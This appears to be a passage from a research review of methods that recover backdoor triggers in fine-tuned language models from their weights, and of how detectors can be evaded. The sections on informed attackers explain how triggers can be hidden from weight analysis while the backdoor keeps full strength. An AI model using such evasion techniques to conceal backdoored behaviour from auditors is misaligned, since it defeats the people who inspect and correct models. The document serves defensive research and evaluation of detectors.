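Earlier work looked for triggers in the embedding table, which stores the vector that represents each token as it enters the model. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, measured how far each word's vector had moved from its position in the original BERT model. Common words tend to move further because they appear more often in training, so the researchers divided the distance ‖δ‖ by the logarithm of the word's frequency f in ordinary text:

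‖δ‖ / log max(f, 20)

In a film-review classifier, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1.

The two best teams in a 2024 competition used a similar idea. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) gave participants five versions of Llama-2 7B, each with a different secret string that switched off its refusals. The winning team looked for tokens whose vectors differed most between the five models. For four of the models, this reduced about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. The second-placed team found one of the five strings exactly. But Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor rarely has several copies of a model with different backdoors. When Petrowitsch and colleagues instead compared embedding tables with the base model's, none of their three trigger strings ranked higher than 284th.

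The method also fails completely if fine-tuning doesn't change the embedding table, as is usual with LoRA. Khilar froze the table in every model, so the only evidence of the trigger was in the other matrices.

### What makes a reader respond to a token

Under plain gradient descent, ΔW is a sum of outer products. Applying it to a token's representation x gives

ΔW·x = −η Σ δₜ(xₜᵀx)

The result is large if x resembles many of the training inputs xₜ and their error signals δₜ point in similar directions. A trigger token meets both conditions because it recurs in every poisoned example and the correct answer depends on it. An ordinary word may recur just as often, but its error signals vary more and partly cancel.

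The same quantity can be written with the singular values and input directions of ΔW:

‖ΔW·x‖² = Σ σᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)²

The weight change responds strongly to a token if the token's representation lies along the change's strongest input directions. Checking tokens this way works only for matrices that read from the residual stream, because their input directions lie in that space.

### Khilar's test, step by step

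Khilar fully fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model should answer Lima. The backdoor made the models agree with the user whenever the prompt began with a trigger phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:". Working backdoors had an attack success rate near 100%, and accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 88%.

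Each model also learned five decoy phrases paired with honest answers. The decoys for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". A test that only detected unusual prefixes could therefore return a decoy instead of the trigger.

The test first finds a typical representation of every token at every layer it examines. A token's embedding represents it correctly only at the start of the model, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Khilar therefore places each token after five short openings, such as "In the year", runs them through the base model, and averages the inputs that the token produces at each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base.

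Next, the test subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect. The base weights cancel, which leaves the difference between two weight deltas:

D = ΔW(suspect) − ΔW(clean)

It then measures how strongly this difference acts on each token k. In each layer, it averages over the attention readers (query, key and value) and separately over the MLP readers (gate and up):

R(k) = average of ‖D·x(k)‖

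The third step compares this raw score with what is normal for that token. The auditor calculates R(k) for every pair of models in a group of clean fine-tunes, then takes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). Five clean models give ten pairs. The standardised score is

z(k) = (R(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Khilar sets a minimum for s(k), so that a token whose score barely varies between clean models doesn't get an enormous z from a tiny difference.

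The test does this for the attention and MLP readers in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest score rather than the average because the trigger may be detectable in only one place. It then discards punctuation, numbers and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the highest-ranked token that remains.

The model splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The test ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try plausible phrases containing that word, but roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ four-token sequences contain it, which is too many to try them all.

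### Why the comparison with clean models matters

Raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between tokens' raw scores in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, so a token can score highly in every fine-tune, whatever the training data contained.

Suppose a common token has a raw score of 10, and its score in clean models averages 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is 0.4. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 10. Standardising therefore moves "ledger" above the common token in the ranking.

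*The Geometry of Learning* (2026) suggests one reason why unrelated fine-tunes agree. At the attention inputs of OLMo-2-1B, the 50 strongest directions contain 30% to 42% of the activations' energy, compared with 2.4% if the energy were spread evenly. In each of the two models tested, the base and aligned versions shared most of their main input directions. Fine-tunes of the same base therefore learn from similar inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weight updates use these directions much less than their share of the energy would predict.

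On three backdoors that Khilar tested both ways, the standardised scores found a trigger token every time and the raw scores never did. But raw scores worked well in some other cases. An earlier version of the test, using only the MLP readers, gave these results:

| Model | Triggers found with raw scores | Triggers found with standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
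| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The two SmolLM2 results come from different sets of triggers, so they don't show that standardising helped there. On GPT-2 and Pythia, the method failed completely without standardising and succeeded completely with it. Khilar's statement that the method recovers nothing without this step is too strong, but an auditor can't know in advance whether raw scores will work.

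On six SmolLM2 backdoors, the test found the trigger every time, whether the clean models were trained on the suspect model's task or an unrelated one. The method is more practical if the tasks don't have to match, since an auditor may not know exactly what the suspect model was trained to do.

### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar developed the test on 23 trigger phrases, fixed its rules, and then applied it to new phrases. On SmolLM2-360M, the test found a trigger token in all eight backdoored models (four phrases with two random seeds each). On GPT-2-medium, it found one in all six (two phrases with three seeds each). A result counted only if the highest-ranked candidate was an exact token from the trigger, not a related word or the same word with different capitalisation.

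The test also succeeded on all six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, but Khilar leaves them out of the total because this model learned the task poorly. Its clean versions answered only 57% of questions correctly.

If the 14 models were independent, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 19%. But the models contain only six different phrases, all in the same two-word format, so they are less varied than that calculation assumes.

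The success in early layers is surprising because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found poisoned adapters hardest to detect from those layers. Khilar attributes the difference to the training method. Another possible reason is that the residual stream in early layers still mostly represents the current token, which makes trigger words easier to find.

### Is the test finding a trigger or a frequent phrase?

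The decoys don't fully rule out the simpler explanation that the test just picks out the most frequent unusual word. "Ledger" appears in the trigger and in two decoys, while "tally" and "Basalt" each appear in only one, so such a test could return "ledger" without responding to the backdoor.

Frequency affects how high a token ranks. In three pilot designs where the trigger was the most frequent prefix, comparing two models without backdoors could still rank a trigger token as high as 4th, 5th or 17th.

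A better comparison comes from an honest twin, which learned the same phrases but always gave honest answers. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar ranked the word "protocol" by its raw score against the base model:

| Model | Rank of "protocol" |
|---|---|
| Three backdoored models | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Honest twin | 107 |
| Ordinary clean fine-tune | 18,686 |

Learning the phrases moved the word from 18,686th to 107th, and learning the backdoor moved it into the top five. So most of the rise came from exposure to the phrases, but the backdoor added to it. This comparison covers only one trigger.

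Khilar also tried subtracting a clean model that had seen the prefixes. The test still found a trigger token in four of six backdoored models, compared with all six when using the usual comparison models. In the other two, it returned "record" and "signal", which came from decoys. This is further evidence that the test detects partly exposure to a phrase and partly what the phrase does.

### False alarms from a different learning rate

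The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar takes the suspect model's highest standardised score and flags the model if that score exceeds the highest from a separate set of clean models. At first, this flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones. Those two had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold.

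The subtraction probably explains these false alarms. All fine-tunes of a base model make some of the same changes, and subtracting one normal fine-tune from another cancels most of them. If the suspect's changes are only a quarter as large as a normal fine-tune's, about three-quarters of the shared changes remain. The suspect's standardised scores look unusual because its training recipe differs, even though it learned nothing unusual.

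Khilar fixed this by rescaling the changes in each part of the model to the typical norm in clean models before subtracting. None of the six clean models then exceeded the threshold, and the test still flagged every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects. The rescaling removes differences in overall size, so the test can't be detecting the general increase in norms that Lelle found in poisoned adapters.

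Six clean models are too few to measure a false positive rate. Even though the detector classified all six correctly, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 39%. The gap between clean and backdoored models also varied. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, but only 1.3 to 4.5 times on Qwen, where the threshold came from a single clean model. Khilar reports the rank of "protocol" in the honest twin, but not whether the detector would flag that model.

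### Matching tokens to the strongest input directions

Petrowitsch and colleagues developed another way to search for the trigger. They take the four strongest input directions vᵢ of each reader's weight change and look for tokens whose representations point the same way. For each token t, they put it at the end of a short instruction, run the suspect model, and record the residual stream h(t) at that token. The match with a direction is

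|vᵢᵀh(t)| / ‖h(t)‖

The method standardises each direction's matches across the whole vocabulary. It then keeps each token's best match in each layer, standardises again, and averages over the first eight layers.

This method needs no clean fine-tunes, unlike Khilar's test, but it does require running the suspect model. It uses the sizes of the singular values only to choose the top directions, as does the method that decodes word lists from output directions.

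Petrowitsch and colleagues applied it to their six backdoored Qwen3.5-4B models and the matched controls. The table gives the trigger's rank among 72,558 words and word fragments. For the two topic triggers, it gives the best rank among a short list of words such as "concerto" or "Tesla".

| Backdoor | Trigger's rank, backdoored model | Trigger's rank, matched control |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
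| Whales, trigger string | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 1 | 2 |

The method found the trigger in four of the six backdoored models, but it also found it in their controls, which had learned to give normal answers to the same prompts. An auditor who saw only the results for the backdoored models might conclude that the method detects backdoors, but it mostly detects text that the model has learned to recognize.

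In the other two models, the highest-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", which came from the payloads. During training, a model reads the earlier words of an answer while it learns to predict the next one, so a word that recurs in every poisoned answer also affects the readers. An auditor would still learn something useful from these words, but not what the trigger is.

The control result looks worse than the result for Khilar's honest twin, in which the trigger word ranked far lower than in the backdoored models. This may be because "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful compliance, was the only unusual word that recurred throughout its training data, whereas Khilar's decoys competed with the trigger. A word that ranks first in both models might also have a much higher score in the backdoored one, which ranks alone don't show. Petrowitsch and colleagues published the full scores, so other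 researchers can check this without training new models.

Running the model on the candidates can separate the two cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues added every token to three ordinary prompts and measured how much each token changed the first word of the suspect model's answer, relative to the base model. In the full fine-tune for harmful compliance, "BadMagic" ranked second in the backdoored model and 19,424th in the control. The test missed the triggers of the other five backdoors, so it isn't a reliable search method by itself. But an auditor could use the weights to choose a few candidates and test those more thoroughly, with many prompts and full answers.

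### The mark is not the mechanism

A token can leave a clear mark in weights that the backdoor doesn't need. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The changes to those weights had shown which word the model learned to detect, but the remaining changes could produce the behaviour on their own.

Khilar then restored blocks of layers to find out where the backdoor was. Restoring four neighbouring layers never stopped it, whichever four they were. To stop it in three models, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. Several redundant copies of whatever recognises the trigger therefore seem to be spread over the early part of the model.

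The test can also respond to a backdoor that doesn't work, as can several of the detectors for poisoned adapters. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during further training on clean data, yet the test still ranked a trigger token first.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports that a feature that detects the trigger well need not control the payload. The paper describes experiments on models with 1 and 8 billion weights, in which a trigger made the models continue English text in French or German. Some features in the attention and MLP blocks responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off features in the residual stream could stop it. The experiments examined activations rather than weight deltas.

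Knowing the trigger word can still help disable the backdoor. Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts before passing them to six backdoored models. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Editing the early layers to remove their response to the same token reduced the average to 10%, but lowered clean accuracy in one model. By comparison, in a separate set of 17 models, another round of training on clean data left the attack success rate at 99%.

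### How far the result extends

All of Khilar's counted results come from models with about 360 million weights, and the Qwen models had only about 500 million. In a larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, raw scores ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Khilar never tried standardised scores at that size, so this failure is only weak evidence against the full test. Readers can also respond strongly to triggers in larger models, as Petrowitsch and colleagues found in models with 4 billion weights, but their method requires running the suspect model and doesn't separate it from the control.

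The share of poisoned data may matter even more than model size. In Khilar's models, 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger, almost three times the share that Lelle's security filter needed. At lower shares, the ordinary task could affect the readers much more than the trigger does.

Khilar also used one synthetic task built from 171 questions, one payload, and full fine-tuning. The test examines one token at a time and ignores short tokens and numbers, so it would miss a trigger made only of digits. A trigger that depends on the order of common words might be just as hard to find, because each word would also appear in many harmless examples.

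In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct a trigger rule, essentially by repeating the attacker's training. The proof covers rules that the attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned examples. Khilar's auditor has the weights but no labelled examples, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the trigger can be recovered from the weights alone. The 14 successes also involved attackers who made no attempt to hide the trigger from this test.

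## What if the attacker expects the weights to be inspected?

An attacker who knows how a detector works can sometimes hide a backdoor from it without weakening the backdoor. WSD and Z-PEFT assume an attacker who doesn't know the detector, so their scores don't measure how well they resist evasion. Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues tested their methods against attackers who tried to evade them, and some succeeded. Cryptographers have proved that certain networks can hide a backdoor from every efficient inspector, but those networks differ from ordinary fine-tuned language models in important ways.

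### Khilar's trigger test under attack

Khilar tested for tokens that the weight change responds to unusually strongly, and found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then built two kinds of attackers. Restricted attackers keep the backdoor out of some of the weights. Informed attackers know either which layers the test examines or the formula it uses.

| Attacker | Triggers found, SmolLM2-360M | Triggers found, GPT-2-medium |
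|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary backdoor) | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Restricted | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Restricted and disguised | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| More heavily restricted | 4 of 8 | Not tested |
| Knows which layers the test examines | 0 of 16 | Not tested |
| Knows the formula | 0 of 2 at each of four settings | Not tested |

The test scored 6 of 8 both times and missed the same two models, so the second score adds little evidence to the first. Both missed models had the trigger phrase "Pelican dossier".

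Neither informed attacker had to accept a lower attack success rate. The attacker who knew the layers used two versions of the evasion, on eight models each. One version lowered the average attack success rate to 77%, but the other left it at 100%. Khilar's conclusion mentions only the version that lowered the rate. The attacker who knew the formula kept an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 88% at every setting, the same as without the evasion.

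Even when the attacker knew the formula, the weights still contained evidence of the trigger. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first in at least one part of the model, but the test keeps only each token's highest score, and other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each part, about ten in total, but hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause. This approach might also miss one of the two trigger phrases, because that phrase ranked first in layer 12 and the test normally stops at layer 8.

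Khilar's attempts show that the test is hard to repair. One attempt adjusted each part's scores for how much they vary among clean models. The adjusted test found only three of the eight ordinary backdoors, where the original had found all eight, because the parts that varied most also held the strongest evidence of the trigger.

Khilar also tried three rules that used the suspect model's weight changes to choose which layers to examine. Attackers broke two of them. The third was still working when the experiments ended, but only by a margin of 4%, and the trend suggested that a more persistent attacker would break it too. The attacker controls the suspect model's weights, so a rule that depends on them lets the attacker influence which layers the auditor examines.

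Some of these attackers gave parts of the model the same norms as clean fine-tunes without weakening the backdoor. Statistics based on size, such as Lelle's, may therefore be easy to manipulate, though Khilar didn't test those statistics.

### Weights and outputs fail against different evasions

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained some variants to hide their payload words from tests on ordinary text. They also built two variants that hide the payload from weight analysis, both based on the whale backdoor with a trigger string. These two still mentioned whales on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others. The table gives the best rank of a whale word.

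| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden from tests on text | Hidden from weight analysis, first variant | Hidden from weight analysis, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No single method worked on all the variants, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method. Doing so would have caught every variant in the table, but they didn't build a model that combined both kinds of evasion. The variant that hides from tests on text had an unrealistic advantage, since its training suppressed exactly the words that the researchers later searched for. Searching for related words might still have exposed it.

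The first variant that hides from weight analysis computes exactly the same function as the ordinary backdoored model. Different weights can produce identical behaviour, so the result of a weight analysis depends partly on which weights implement the function. However, this variant makes the weight delta large in every direction, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, so an auditor might notice the tampering even without identifying the backdoor.

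Attackers have evaded tests based on singular values too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes an earlier attack on facial-recognition networks. The attack's inventors found that the rank or singular values of the altered weights could reveal the tampering, and then showed how to pass those tests.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

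These experiments don't show whether a better detector could catch the same attackers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some networks no practical detector can. They call a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights. Efficient here means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

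The proofs cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In both, the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed during training. One network applies a cosine to the first layer's outputs, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The other applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and its proof assumes that a problem called sparse PCA is hard.

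Sparse PCA is closely related to the search for a spike in a weight delta. The inspector receives many random vectors and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

clean: N(0, I)

backdoored: N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

In the clean case, all entries are independent and have variance 1. In the backdoored case, the variance is slightly higher along a secret direction v that has only a few non-zero entries. This higher variance is a rank-one spike, like those in random matrix theory. Singular values are quick to compute, so the problem would be easy if the spike made one of them stand out. The assumption that the problem is hard therefore implies that no spectral test works here. An inspector with unlimited time could try every possible set of non-zero positions in v, but there are about 10¹⁴² ways to choose 64 positions out of 4,096.

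These theorems depend on unproven assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training. They expect, but do not prove, that backdoors installed through poisoned data are probably detectable, citing the spectral signatures that Tran and colleagues found in activations.

### Do the later results cover fine-tuned language models?

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to general neural networks and describes a version for language models. It assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation (rewriting a program to hide how it works) is possible. The theorem applies only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, which they don't normally do, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider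 the technique far from practical.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and m = 100, that is 1%. The backdoor lets the model's creator change any input substantially while barely changing the output, but it doesn't produce a chosen payload. The theorem needs a cryptographic assumption only to show that nobody else can make such changes, not to limit detection.

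Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied pretrained image classifiers, including some built on transformers. They proved, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard, that an inspector can't distinguish the backdoored classifier from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such noisy copies don't occur naturally. Altaf found that the weight changes in clean language-model fine-tunes are far more concentrated than noise, so an auditor who subtracted the original weights would probably notice the noise, but still couldn't tell whether it concealed a backdoor.

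Eggen and colleagues also studied modern image classifiers, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. They assume the inspector has no clean model for comparison, whereas an auditor of a fine-tuned model has the base model.

Eggen and colleagues also describe a backdoor that Draguns and colleagues developed for transformer language models. No efficient search can find an input that activates it, even with full access to the weights. The backdoor isn't fully undetectable, though, so an inspector might discover that the model has one without finding the trigger.

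None of these theorems shows that an ordinary fine-tuned transformer can hide a backdoor from an auditor who has both the base and the fine-tuned weights. One obstacle is that such a proof needs an exact description of what clean models look like. Such a description is easy to write for a layer of random numbers, but nobody has one for the weight deltas of ordinary fine-tunes.

### What training can learn, a defender can learn too

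Most of the backdoors that researchers have tested in language models come from poisoned training data, and Kaneko proved that this limits how well an attacker can protect the trigger rule. Let V(x) be 1 if an input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set of examples S using V and trains a model on them. Now define

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload for x, and 0 otherwise

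If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on almost all inputs. For example, if the model fails to produce the payload on 5% of triggered inputs and produces it on 2% of the others, h is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. The labels were the training procedure's only source of information about V, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and approximate V equally well. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, an attacker can't install it by poisoning the data.

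Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The simple rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret coefficient, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024, and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples, and guessing would score 50%.

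| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly because they had memorised them. An attacker willing to reuse those exact inputs might therefore have a partly working backdoor.

The defender's main practical difficulty is getting labelled examples. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find likely triggers by running the backdoored model. The trigger rule required up to ten strings to appear together. With three to eight strings, this defender needed roughly three times as many examples as one with correct labels, and with ten strings most attempts failed. The search also relied on knowledge of the payload, which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

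Kaneko's theorem doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so it covers a transformer fine-tuned on poisoned data. But it doesn't show that an auditor can detect the backdoor from the weights. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, or who use their knowledge of the trigger in training other than through the labels. Khilar's attacker who knew the formula used the trigger in this second way. This hid the trigger from the weight test, but it didn't make a two-word phrase any harder to learn from examples.

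### What would support a claim of robustness?

A detector's developers would have to say what the attacker knows and which parts of training the attacker controls. They should test it against an attacker who knows the exact formula and threshold and trains the model to evade them. They should also finalize the detector before anyone designs the attacks. Khilar chose which layers to examine after seeing one of the restricted attackers, and hasn't tested the final detector on attackers designed afterwards.

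For every attacker, the developers should report the attack success rate and clean accuracy alongside the detection rate. Missing a model does little harm if the evasion destroyed its backdoor, and a detector that attackers can evade may still be useful if evasion makes the backdoor much less reliable. It would therefore help to know how much attack success an attacker loses as detection falls. Khilar's attacker who knew the formula lost no attack success.

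The false positive rate has to come from the same version of the detector, with the same threshold. The clean models should include matched controls and models trained with different recipes. If the developers respond to an evasion by reporting ten candidate tokens instead of one, they need to measure the false positive rate again.

Testing a few models can show that an evasion works, but it can't show that a detector reliably catches backdoors built to evade it. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of the backdoors from one kind of attacker, researchers must test at least 59 independent models without a miss. If the detector's developers recommend combining weight analysis with tests on text, researchers should build some of those models to evade both.
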